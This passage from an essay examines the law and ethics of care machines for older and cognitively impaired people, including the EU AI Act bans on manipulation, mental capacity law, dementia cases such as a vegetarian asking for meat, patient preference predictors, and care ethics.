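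The bans on manipulation and exploitation both require that the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, and that this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The manipulation ban also requires that the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. The exploitation ban doesn't, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves. The makers needn't have intended any of this, so a language model that has learned manipulative techniques from its training data can fall under the manipulation ban.

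The Commission gives the example of a robot for older people that exploits their vulnerability and forces them into activities against their will. The ban covers the robot if this can significantly worsen their mental health and cause serious psychological harm. In judging harm, the Commission considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the person is. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant harm, though an effect that is minor for most people may be significant for an elderly person.

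Honest persuasion remains legal. The Commission describes it as open influence that gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. An app that teaches a language subliminally also isn't manipulative if users know about the technique and freely agree to it. Medical treatment may use such techniques under similar conditions, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

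The requirement of significant harm leaves out most well-meant deception. The Commission concludes that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking isn't banned, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. This fits awkwardly with its own account of manipulation as covert influence that undermines autonomy. By the Commission's reasoning about the chatbot, a machine that tricked Mrs Brandt into taking her water tablet would probably be legal under these two bans, since the tablet is good for her heart, though one that frightened her every week until she became too anxious to leave the house might not be.

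The bans have other gaps. Loneliness that anybody might experience doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation under the exploitation ban, although the manipulation ban may cover a companion that makes people dangerously dependent on it. A daughter who uses a machine only in private life isn't bound by the Act's duties for professional users, even if she sets it to bully her mother, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the product. Other laws fill some of these gaps. Data protection law governs what the machine may record and pass on, and EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. Consumer law would help Mrs Brandt more if the machine tricked her into renewing her subscription than if it tricked her into taking a tablet.

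A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission formally adopted its guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. About a year after the bans began to apply in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

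## What should the machine do when a person cannot decide alone?

Most of what a machine should do for Mrs Brandt depends on her ability to make her own decisions. Misselhorn likewise restricts the moral avatar to people who are physically frail but "not cognitively impaired". Yet many people who need care have dementia, and other conditions can take away the ability to decide for a few days. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked this ability when they faced an important medical decision. An infection could leave Mrs Brandt confused within days, so her machine also needs a plan for when she can't decide.

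### One decision at a time

People have or lack decision-making capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice
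- retain it
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision by any means

A person can have the capacity to make a decision even if she remembers the relevant information only briefly. If a woman understands her options at breakfast and has forgotten them by ten, her decision at breakfast may still be valid, and a machine's quiz at ten wouldn't show whether it was. Other people must assume that she has capacity unless it is established that she lacks it, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity.

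*Making decisions in someone's best interests*, a guide from the UK charity Compassion in Dying, gives the example of a person with advanced dementia who can choose what to eat today but can't decide whether to refuse resuscitation. A machine with a single setting for "has dementia" would get one of these decisions wrong.

### Best interests, or will and preferences

If a person lacks capacity, the Act requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests, which include more than her health. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also consult her carers and anyone she has named, where practicable. He must involve her as far as he can, consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and look for less restrictive options.

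A machine could help with much of this by keeping Mrs Brandt's written statements, reporting what she said today or suggesting that a choice wait until her infection clears. But the Act leaves the decision to humans. Only an individual aged 18 or over can hold a lasting power of attorney for someone's welfare, so Mrs Brandt couldn't appoint her machine. Carers are also protected from liability only if they take reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity, and a nurse who relied only on a machine's assessment might struggle to show that she had done so.

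Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people legal capacity, which includes the right to make decisions that have legal effect. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), concludes that poor decision-making skills do not justify taking this right away. The Committee rejects tests like the English one because people apply them in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities, and because the tests presume that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind.

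The Committee wants people to receive support in making decisions. For example, a person might choose a trusted friend to explain things to her, or communicate by gesture. If nobody can establish what she wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

States dispute how far this goes, and the Committee has complained of a "general misunderstanding" of their duties. It hasn't softened its position, and in 2025 it urged North Korea to abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). However, Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, notes that the Committee has given little guidance on what the new standard contains.

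Suppose a woman with dementia wants to walk out into the snow at two in the morning to meet her mother, who died forty years ago. Under the English approach, a carer may keep her indoors if this is in her best interests. A supporter of the Committee might reach the same result by interpreting her wish as a longing for comfort and pointing out that she has never wanted to freeze. Critics can fairly object that this is a best-interests decision under another name. But the supporter still has to justify the decision with facts about this woman, not with what most people would consider good for her.

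The two approaches would require different things from a machine:

| | Best interests | Will and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Help her decide by all practicable means | Give her the support she wants, or none if she declines it |
| If support fails | Give a human decision-maker her past and present wishes and the less restrictive options | Give her supporters evidence of what she wants |
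| Judging her capacity | A human must do this before deciding for her | Nobody may use the result to remove her right to decide |
| When plans made in advance take effect | For a welfare attorney, when she lacks capacity | At the point she has chosen |

The Committee also wants protection against undue influence, whose signs include fear, threats, deception and manipulation. That protection should cover the machine's own behaviour, because a confused person may be unable to tell that it is steering her.

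### Earlier values or present wishes

Neither approach settles what to do when a person's earlier values conflict with what she wants now. The best-known dispute about this is between the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or being free of pain. Critical interests concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one, such as being loyal or living by her faith. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. His argument runs roughly as follows:

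1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values.
2. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes don't express autonomy in this sense.
3. Her earlier decision did express it, and losing capacity doesn't cancel the decision.
4. So respecting her autonomy means following the earlier decision, even though she now enjoys her life.

Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin thought about whether their lives form a coherent whole. The present Margo is the one who will suffer or benefit, and Dresser thought that policy should protect her.

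There is some evidence for Dresser's point about ignorance. In *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, people with dementia and their relatives often based their wishes on frightening images of the condition, which may not match how people with advanced dementia experience it. This is a good reason to be cautious about a document like Margo's, but a much weaker objection to a moral commitment that has nothing to do with dementia. For example, someone can believe that killing animals for food is wrong without knowing what Alzheimer's disease is like.

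The bioethicist Karin Jongsma defends earlier values by arguing that people don't choose what dementia makes them forget. *The problem of value change* replies that people don't choose most of their values either, since these come from parents, schooling and chance meetings. We respect values because people affirm them, and some people with fairly advanced dementia can still do that. This reply is strong when a person has come to care about something new, but weaker when she has merely forgotten what she cared about, because forgetting a value isn't the same as affirming its opposite.

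A person's present experience must sometimes take priority over their earlier commitments, though. A woman who once refused all painkillers on religious grounds may now be in agony, frightened, and unable to remember her religion. Leaving her in pain for a faith that no longer means anything to her would be cruel. So neither side can be right in every case. Much depends on how badly following the old commitment would hurt the person now, and on whether carers can satisfy the present wish in some other way.

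### A vegetarian asks for meat

Mr Hale, a hypothetical man with moderate dementia, gave up meat fifty years ago because he thought killing animals was wrong. One evening he asks his meal-ordering machine for bacon.

Similar things happen to real people. Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes a man who had been vegetarian for over thirty years and whose son found him eating ham sandwiches in hospital. He had forgotten he was vegetarian. His wife then told their son never to let her eat meat, and she later developed dementia too. Vegetarian for Life's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024) reports that an ethics committee in Sweden decided that serving meat was the best solution for Oscar, a committed vegan with Alzheimer's disease. *Before, Behind and Beyond* describes staff who made a similar choice for a lifelong teetotaller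 who began to ask for alcohol.

A machine whose value profile was frozen at the onset of Mr Hale's dementia would refuse him the bacon. This follows Dworkin and protects a conviction that Mr Hale can no longer defend. But dementia rarely has a clear starting date, so somebody would have to choose one. The freeze would also apply to everything else in the profile. If Mr Hale disliked company at 70 and loves it at 80, the machine would still keep visitors away.

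A machine that kept learning would soon forget that he was a vegetarian. Suppose it scores his commitment from 0 to 1 and updates the score after each meal:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest meal,

where a meal counts as 1 without meat and 0 with it. Starting from 1, seven meals with meat bring the score down to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A few days of bacon would then outweigh fifty years without it.

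The machine might also mistake the effect of menu order for a preference. Elder's *The Challenges of Vegetarians and Vegans Living with Dementia*, published by a care company, mentions a woman with dementia who remembers only the first or last dish read out to her, and chooses it. If Mr Hale does the same and the menu always ends with the pie, the machine will conclude that he likes pie. It could check by changing the order of the dishes.

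Asking a human to decide avoids both problems but takes time, and Mr Hale is hungry now. His daughter may be as torn as the machine's designers. If she gets a message about every meal, she may start approving whatever he asks for without thinking.

A better machine would first help him decide. It could say, "You've told me you don't eat animals. Would you like a vegetarian sausage, or do you want bacon anyway?" If he is horrified at what he nearly ate, the problem is solved. If he says he remembers and has had enough of being a vegetarian, he may have changed his mind, as people without dementia do.

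The hard case is when the reminder means nothing to him. He knows that bacon is meat and that he wants some, which may be all he needs to understand to choose his supper. But if the relevant information includes his reasons for refusing meat all his life, he may lack capacity for this decision. The Act's definition doesn't settle which is right. A good reason to leave the choice to him is that people with severe dementia control so little else. A therapist quoted in *A shared decision-making model about care for people with severe dementia* said that food was the only thing such patients in hospital still had authority over.

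Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* advises that carers can't ignore a person's current wishes or treat an earlier plan as completely fixed, and suggests meat substitutes. Offering these is a sensible first step for the machine too, as long as it tells Mr Hale they are vegetarian. If he enjoys them as much as bacon, his present wish gives little reason to override his old conviction. If he rejects every substitute and stops eating, his present need should take priority, as it did with the painkillers. In cases between these, someone who knows him should decide, and the machine should offer him other food he likes until they do.

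His wishes would have been easier to follow if he had written an advance directive, a set of instructions for when he can't decide. The most helpful instruction would be "If I ask for meat and can't remember why I gave it up, don't give me any." A value profile records only that he avoided meat, whereas this instruction covers the situation that has arisen. In England, whoever decides for him would have to consider this written statement, but it wouldn't bind them as a valid advance refusal of medical treatment does.

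### Predicting what someone would have wanted

Many people leave no instructions, or only vague ones. In much of the United States, doctors then ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this "substituted judgment."

Surrogates are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report a review of 16 studies in which surrogates predicted the treatments patients would choose in imaginary situations. Their predictions matched the patients' own answers about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

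Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that ignored the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was as accurate as the surrogates.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, called a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version in which a language model would learn from the patient's own emails, blog posts and health records. Doctors could use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what the patient would want.

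Researchers have begun to test tools that predict what patients would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to test three models that predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than the participants' partners did.

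In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a language model as their proxy. Participants described their values, decided whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, and then saw the model's recommendation and reasons. After each round, the researchers put the participant's latest answers into the next prompt. Participants agreed with the model in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), including nine in which it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. The model matched their original choices in 56 cases.

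| Who or what made the prediction | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 16 studies, 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs | about 68% |
| Surrogates | Easier set of life-saving scenarios | 78.4% |
| The 1 percent rule | The same scenarios | 78.5% |
| Best Swiss model | Resuscitation | 70.6% |
| Sim and colleagues' model | Resuscitation, 15 people | 74.7% |

Only the second and third rows allow a direct comparison, because the others involve different people and questions.

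Percentages like these can also look better than they are. In the first scenario of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, surrogates predicted 96 percent of 200 patients' choices. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the treatment, so a program that always guessed "yes" would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Since 97.5 percent of the surrogates also answered "yes", chance agreement is

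0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951,

and kappa is

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. We would likewise need to know how many of the Swiss participants wanted resuscitation to judge how good 70.6 percent is.

Researchers don't yet know how much a person's own words would improve predictions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models 20 examples of a person's moral choices hardly helped them predict that person's other choices. A simple program trained on the same examples was right about 82 percent of the time when people had to pick a patient, so the examples did contain useful information. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect better results from further training on a person's writing, but they haven't yet tested their full design.

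They also admit that nobody can fully verify such a prediction. The patient can't confirm it while she lacks capacity, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore have to compare predictions with what people who still have capacity say about imaginary situations. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model could match all of someone's answers and still be wrong by the time she falls ill.

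### A right answer without authority

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help with the factual question, but even a perfect one would not settle whether others should act on its prediction.

Funer and Hempeler would base a decision first on what the patient said she wanted, then on what others presume she would have wanted, and last on her best interests. They rely on an argument by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, the philosophers whose judgments also guided MedEthEx. An advance directive is evidence of what a person wants, but by writing one she also makes a decision. A prediction is only evidence, however accurate, which is why nobody would let a program fill in Mrs Brandt's ballot paper even if it could predict her vote with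 99 percent accuracy.

The comparison with voting is limited because nobody has to cast Mrs Brandt's vote, but doctors must decide whether to resuscitate her. If she has left no instructions, a good prediction is much better than a guess. Funer and Hempeler accept this, but want developers to work on helping people write directives while they can.

Predictors could also help with that by filling in a draft directive, which the person then corrects and approves while she has capacity. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion. Mrs Brandt's machine might draft "If I am confused and refuse my water tablet, ask my nurse", and she could change "nurse" to "daughter". The instruction would then have her authority, even though a machine wrote the first version. The model may have helped the people behind the nine reversals in Sim and colleagues' study to think, or it may simply have persuaded them,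 so Mrs Brandt should write down her own answer before she sees the machine's.

Relatives who act as surrogates have their own concerns about predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that surrogates and doctors might feel bound to obey an accurate predictor. A person could prevent this by stating in her directive whether the prediction is advice or an instruction.

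### Should the machine judge capacity?

All of this requires somebody to notice when a person can no longer make a decision. A care machine is with her all day and might detect a change before anyone else. That is a reason to let it judge her capacity, but it could make two kinds of mistake.

The machine could classify a competent refusal as confusion. Mrs Brandt's reason for skipping her tablet may be flagged as odd if the software has no information about the choir, and a hearing problem or a strong accent could make her answers seem muddled. She could then lose a decision that is rightfully hers, and a wrong entry in her record might lead staff to doubt what she says next.

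The machine could also leave a confused person unprotected. A man with diabetes might refuse his insulin because he wrongly believes he has already had it. If the machine accepts his refusal, he could become dangerously ill, even though he never decided to go without insulin.

Invented figures can show why even an accurate machine would make many mistakes. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 percent of refusals by people who lack capacity and 90 percent of those by people who have it. The table shows the results for 1,000 refusals in each of two settings.

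| | At home | Dementia ward |
|---|---|---|
| People who lack capacity | 50 | 500 |
| Of these, the machine flags | 45 | 450 |
| Of these, the machine misses | 5 | 50 |
| Capable people the machine flags | 95 | 50 |

At home, 95 of the machine's 140 warnings, or 68 percent, would be about people who were able to refuse. On the ward, only 10 percent of its warnings would be wrong, but it would miss ten times as many people who needed protection. A company that tested the machine on a ward and sold it for home use could therefore give a very misleading impression of how well it works there.

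Checking only refusals would also be unfair. If the machine questions Mrs Brandt's capacity when she says no but never when she says yes, it is testing whether she agrees with her doctor. The UN Committee criticises this as judging people's capacity by the outcome of their decisions. Checking only refusals would also miss the confused person who swallows whatever she is given.

*How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* describes competence as a continuum and quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm's view that no set of rules can relieve carers of the duty to assess a person's wishes themselves. But it adds that a list of points to consider can help them. A machine could supply such points and leave the assessment to the carer. It might report that Mr Hale understood the question this morning but not this evening, or that he gave the same answer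 in three different wordings.

A care machine could also do a lot to help people keep their capacity to decide. It could explain a choice in shorter sentences, show a picture, check that a hearing aid is switched on, or wait for the time of day when the person is most alert. Both the Mental Capacity Act and the UN Committee call for this kind of help, and it does little harm if the machine has misjudged the person.

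If a refusal still looks confused and the danger is serious, the machine should ask a human to assess the person. A modest suspicion could be enough, because a needless visit does much less harm than wrongly overruling her. Setting the threshold for calling at a 20 percent probability that she lacks capacity would treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless call. While she is well, she should choose whom the machine calls.

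The machine may have to act before anyone arrives, as with the woman who wants to walk into the snow. It can turn on the lights, talk to her about her mother and ring a neighbour. Locking the door is more serious, because the Act counts any restriction of a person's movement as restraint, even if she doesn't resist. A carer may restrain someone who lacks capacity only if he reasonably believes it necessary to prevent harm to her, and if the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A human should make that judgment before anyone gives the machine control of the lock. Locking her in every night might deprive her of her liberty, which normally requires a court decision or formal authorisation.

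## Is individual autonomy the right value to put first in care?

A machine that finds a human to decide for a confused person still treats deciding alone as normal and needing help as the exception. Care ethics, a tradition of moral philosophy that grew out of feminist work in the 1980s, holds instead that everybody depends on other people, most obviously in childhood, illness and old age, and that much of morality consists in responding well to each other's needs. On this view, a machine that lets Mrs Brandt manage without anybody may be pursuing the wrong goal.

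### What care ethics asks

Care ethicists object to treating morality as a set of general rules for separate, independent individuals, as Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. Many of them follow the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases and matches each with a moral quality:

- Caring about: somebody notices a need (attentiveness).
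- Taking care of: somebody accepts that they should do something about it (responsibility).
- Care-giving: somebody does the work, and does it well (competence).
- Care-receiving: the carer finds out how the person responds (responsiveness).

Tronto later added "caring with", in which the citizens of a democracy look after one another, which takes trust and solidarity.

Someone who starts from autonomy asks who may decide about Mrs Brandt's tablet on Thursday, while a care ethicist asks whether anyone has noticed why she skips it, whether anyone has taken responsibility for helping, whether that person knows enough about heart medicines, and how Mrs Brandt responded to the suggestion. A machine could accept every refusal and still do badly on all four counts. For example, it might accurately log her missed Thursday tablets for a year without anyone finding out that she skips them because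 the only toilet at her rehearsal hall is up two flights of stairs.

Care ethicists can accept self-determination. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* (Wang, Tannou and colleagues, 2023) cites Giovanni Maio's view that care relationships are unequal because one person needs the other more, but the people in them remain equals who determine their own lives and goals. Pirni and colleagues want designers to use autonomy and vulnerability together as guiding principles.

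Critics of autonomy are often objecting to independence, which Sorell and Draper already separated from autonomy. *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home* (2025), a literature review, warns that people who manage without support don't necessarily make autonomous decisions. Suppose a dispenser replaces the nurse's morning visit and reports each refusal to Mrs Brandt's daughter. Mrs Brandt is more independent because she no longer needs the nurse, but she has lost control over who knows what she takes, which makes her less autonomous.

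### Is it a mistake to prefer a machine?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh goes further and criticises the wish for independence itself. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, lists criteria for good care, including plenty of human contact, the involvement of relatives and friends, and practical skill on the carer's part. One criterion applies to the patient, who should accept some vulnerability and dependence on others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

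1. Depending on other people is part of being human.
2. Some people value their independence so highly that they would rather have a machine look after them than a person.
3. They don't become independent that way, because they now depend on the machine.
4. By refusing human care, they deny the social side of their nature, and risk the dignity they wanted to protect.

Misselhorn replies that this view risks patronising people who need care, because it doesn't accept their desire for self-determination as a genuine moral claim. She adds that nobody should be forced to use a care system and that the system must not leave its user isolated.

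Coeckelbergh is right about the first and third steps, but the fourth doesn't follow from a preference about a single task. Mrs Brandt might prefer a machine to a stranger for help on the toilet. She would still depend on her nurse, the other altos and the friend who drives her to rehearsal. She might even choose the machine for the sake of that friendship, because she doesn't want her friend to have to wipe her as well. The argument is much stronger against replacing all of a person's human contact, particularly if a health service does this to save money.

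Coeckelbergh's own account requires good care to respect patients' autonomy, so he can tell Mrs Brandt that her preference is a mistake, but he has no grounds for taking the machine away.

Misselhorn's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who would dismiss a person's wish for a machine or refuse to fulfil it, but it is weaker against the criticism that the person values the wrong thing. Telling a capable adult this need not be patronising, since the critic assumes that she can follow an argument and reject it.

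People's choices also depend on what care they can get. Coeckelbergh thinks that much human care already resembles machine work, because organisations have divided it into small, specialised tasks. If the alternative is a different stranger every morning with ten minutes and a checklist, someone may choose the machine even if they value human care highly. And if enough people choose it, the service may cut human visits, even for those who want them. Letting each person decide won't prevent this. Misselhorn recognises part of the problem, since she questions whether automation is necessary to deal with staff shortages and suggests letting more care workers migrate.

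Putting autonomy first is a good way to decide who has the final say in care, but it doesn't reliably show whether the care is good.

### Relational autonomy

Some philosophers want to redefine autonomy rather than rank it lower. In her Delft doctoral dissertation, *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) argues that designers of care robots tend to equate autonomy with deciding and managing alone. Her example is KOMPAÏ, a European robot that sends health data to staff, makes video calls and supports people as they walk. Li grants that the robot gives its users more freedom to plan their day. But someone who practises walking with the robot no longer practises with a carer, who may have been one of the few people she talked to.

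Li makes three objections to the individualistic idea of autonomy. It leaves out the relationships that make people who they are. It treats the ability to decide as all or nothing, when many people can make some decisions and prefer to make them with others. And it presents an ideal dominant in Western societies as universal.

She defines relational autonomy as the ability to make one's own decisions and act on them while considering one's social context. This definition excludes very little, since nearly everybody considers their family. *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* (2025) takes a more useful claim from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, which is that other people's influence on what we want doesn't necessarily undermine our autonomy. Designers then have to distinguish support from pressure. Mrs Brandt's daughter influences her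 mother without pressuring her if she says "I'd worry if you skipped it", but "Then I won't drive you to choir" is pressure.

In 2019 Li interviewed five residents and eight caregivers at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, about what makes care good. They emphasised human bonds, attentive staff, respect and prompt help. One resident said the bells were "useless decorations" because it took at least ten minutes for anyone to come after she rang in an emergency. Li concludes that the participants valued social relationships more than individualistic autonomy.

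The interviews support this only weakly. Li asked about good care, not about who should make decisions, so people had little reason to mention decision-making. Only two of the eight quotations she gives under these four headings come from residents. One caregiver wanted staff to respect residents' opinions about their treatment, which an individualist would want too. The study included no comparable European home, so the interviews can't show a cultural difference. Li herself suggests the findings may be universal.

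### The same data, two daughters

Relational autonomy has clearer consequences for a particular machine setting, such as one that sends a daughter a daily list of the medicines her mother has taken. Suppose Mrs Brandt's neighbour, Mrs Keller, goes through her tablets with her daughter on the phone every evening, because she finds the leaflets frightening and thinks more clearly when they talk. The list helps her make decisions she can stand by. Mrs Brandt's daughter uses the same list to argue that her mother should give up the choir and move into a home. After a month, Mrs Brandt takes the tablet on Thursdays to avoid a phone call from her daughter.

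*Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care* argues that sharing information with loved ones is not a violation of privacy. This is true of Mrs Keller, but not in general, because not all loved ones can be trusted with that information. Relatives also disagree about privacy. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025), a study of only children, one participant thought privacy protection was unnecessary between relatives, while another said that so much monitoring would be like a boarding school. In *An Accessible Multifunctional System to Support Safe and Independent Aging in Place* (2025), older people preferred to choose what they shared, while informal carers often favoured constant surveillance.

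Asking each woman for her consent at the start would be a good beginning, but both might say yes. A designer who took relational autonomy seriously would make further changes:

- The private check on Mrs Brandt's settings after a few weeks also covers what has happened since her daughter began to receive the list.
- Mrs Brandt can share some facts and not others, for example falls but not refusals.
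- If she is unsure about a decision, the machine offers to call someone she likes to talk things over with.
- The care provider checks whether she sees fewer people than before the machine arrived.

Relational autonomy doesn't entitle a care machine to overrule its user. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (2024), which discusses a home-care robot called ROB-IN, defends relational autonomy but holds that designers shouldn't program the robot to override its user's decisions. It does allow the robot to take part in potentially paternalistic actions by humans, if those actions meet separate ethical standards. This exception needs narrow limits, because a controlling son could otherwise describe his orders to the robot as part of a supportive relationship.

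### Analysing a practice instead of ranking values

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who co-wrote the critique of moral machines with Robbins, has turned care ethics into a design method. She starts from value-sensitive design, which builds human values into a technology from the beginning but does not specify which values. Her care-centred version uses Tronto's attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness (which she also calls reciprocity). Designers study what these values mean in a particular practice, such as feeding or bathing, and for the particular people and place involved.

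In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) use the example of lifting a patient out of bed. The external goal is to move her safely into a wheelchair at a suitable angle, speed and force. But lifting is also a practice through which a vulnerable patient learns to trust her carer, and that trust later makes her more honest about her symptoms and more willing to take her medicine. They conclude that a robot may take over the part that serves the external goal, provided it doesn't also take over the part that is valuable because patient and carer do it together.

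Applied to Mrs Brandt's morning tablet, the method might produce this comparison:

| Element | A nurse brings the tablet | A dispenser releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Sees her swollen ankles | Registers whether she took it |
| Responsibility | Takes up the problem of choir days | Depends on someone reading the log |
| Competence | Can explain the medicine, but may be late | Reliable about dose and time |
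| Responsiveness | Hears why she refuses and adapts | Accepts a yes or a no |

A value profile would determine what the machine does when health and privacy conflict. This comparison shows that something is lost even on ordinary mornings when nothing conflicts. Mrs Brandt takes her tablet without complaint, but nobody looks at her ankles any more. The remedy might be to use a dispenser on six days and have someone make an unhurried visit on the seventh, which we would not have discovered by adjusting the machine's weights.

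The method is less helpful when values conflict. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) observes that the method seems to assume that the four elements and enough detail about the context will resolve any such conflict. But an attentive and competent nurse who has listened to Mrs Brandt still has to decide whether to tell the doctor. Existing practices can also be bad. If a home has always washed its residents at six in the morning, a designer who studies the routine closely may build a robot that continues it.

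### What happened when an engineer tried it

According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024), no known empirical study had followed van Wynsberghe's method. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis also from Delft, then tried the method at a Dutch robotics company, on software for steering a wheeled robot past people in corridors. The method has six steps: describe the practice, identify its values, describe the robot, analyse the practice with the robot in it, compare the two, and make recommendations.

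Engineers and care staff meant different things by the same words. One engineer described attentiveness as a sensor that triggers an alarm when a patient leaves the bed. A care worker talked about real contact and the feeling that the robot was moving along with you.

The method also goes straight from describing the robot to evaluating it, with no guidance for the months in which engineers build it. Landuyt saw what can happen without such guidance when reading the navigation code the project had inherited. The code gave a fixed weight of 11 to passing people consistently on one side and 2 to making progress towards the destination. Landuyt interprets this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, but the ratio means this only if both quantities vary over similar ranges. Still, a programmer had set the trade-off in the code, and the robot had no setting for changing it.

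Landuyt then asked 20 people to compare two ways of steering a robot in simulated encounters. In hospitals they mostly preferred the standard software, which kept to a predictable line. In care homes they preferred an experimental version that moved aside, and they found the standard robot unresponsive because it stopped and waited. In an emergency, people in both places preferred the experimental version.

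Landuyt concludes that no single way of moving is caring in every place, which fits van Wynsberghe's emphasis on context. The test can't establish much more, because the simulated pedestrians never reacted to the robot and the experimental software handled walls badly, which may be why hospital staff disliked it. Only two of the 20 participants were user or support representatives, so the results mostly reflect the views of people who work in or around care. Using one setting for each type of building would also treat everyone inside alike, although residents of the same home can want different things.

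### Families that decide together

In many families, several people share important medical decisions. Li describes older people in China who ask relatives and doctors for advice and consider the whole family's interests before choosing a treatment. She also cites a 1991 study from Japan in which doctors were reluctant to give a diagnosis to the patient alone and strongly preferred to involve the family, though a study that old is poor evidence of what Japanese patients want today. The pattern isn't limited to East Asia. Li mentions research on patients who chose to die in hospital mainly to spare their relatives, whatever they would have preferred for themselves.

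In Confucian ethics, looking after one's parents is a duty, and people become better by fulfilling it. If a machine takes over all the work, a son may lose something important even though his mother is clean, fed and content. This is a good reason to let a family keep some tasks for itself, such as cooking the evening meal. But it doesn't entitle the son to wash his mother if she would rather have the machine do it. In many families, the work would also fall to a daughter-in-law who was never asked.

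Suppose Mrs Lin, who is 83 and fully capable of making her own decisions, lives with her son's family, and they have always made decisions about her care together. On its first day, the machine asks her privately who may decide about her medicines. Her son is offended because he thinks the family should answer this question together, and that by asking her alone, the machine has already treated the choice as hers.

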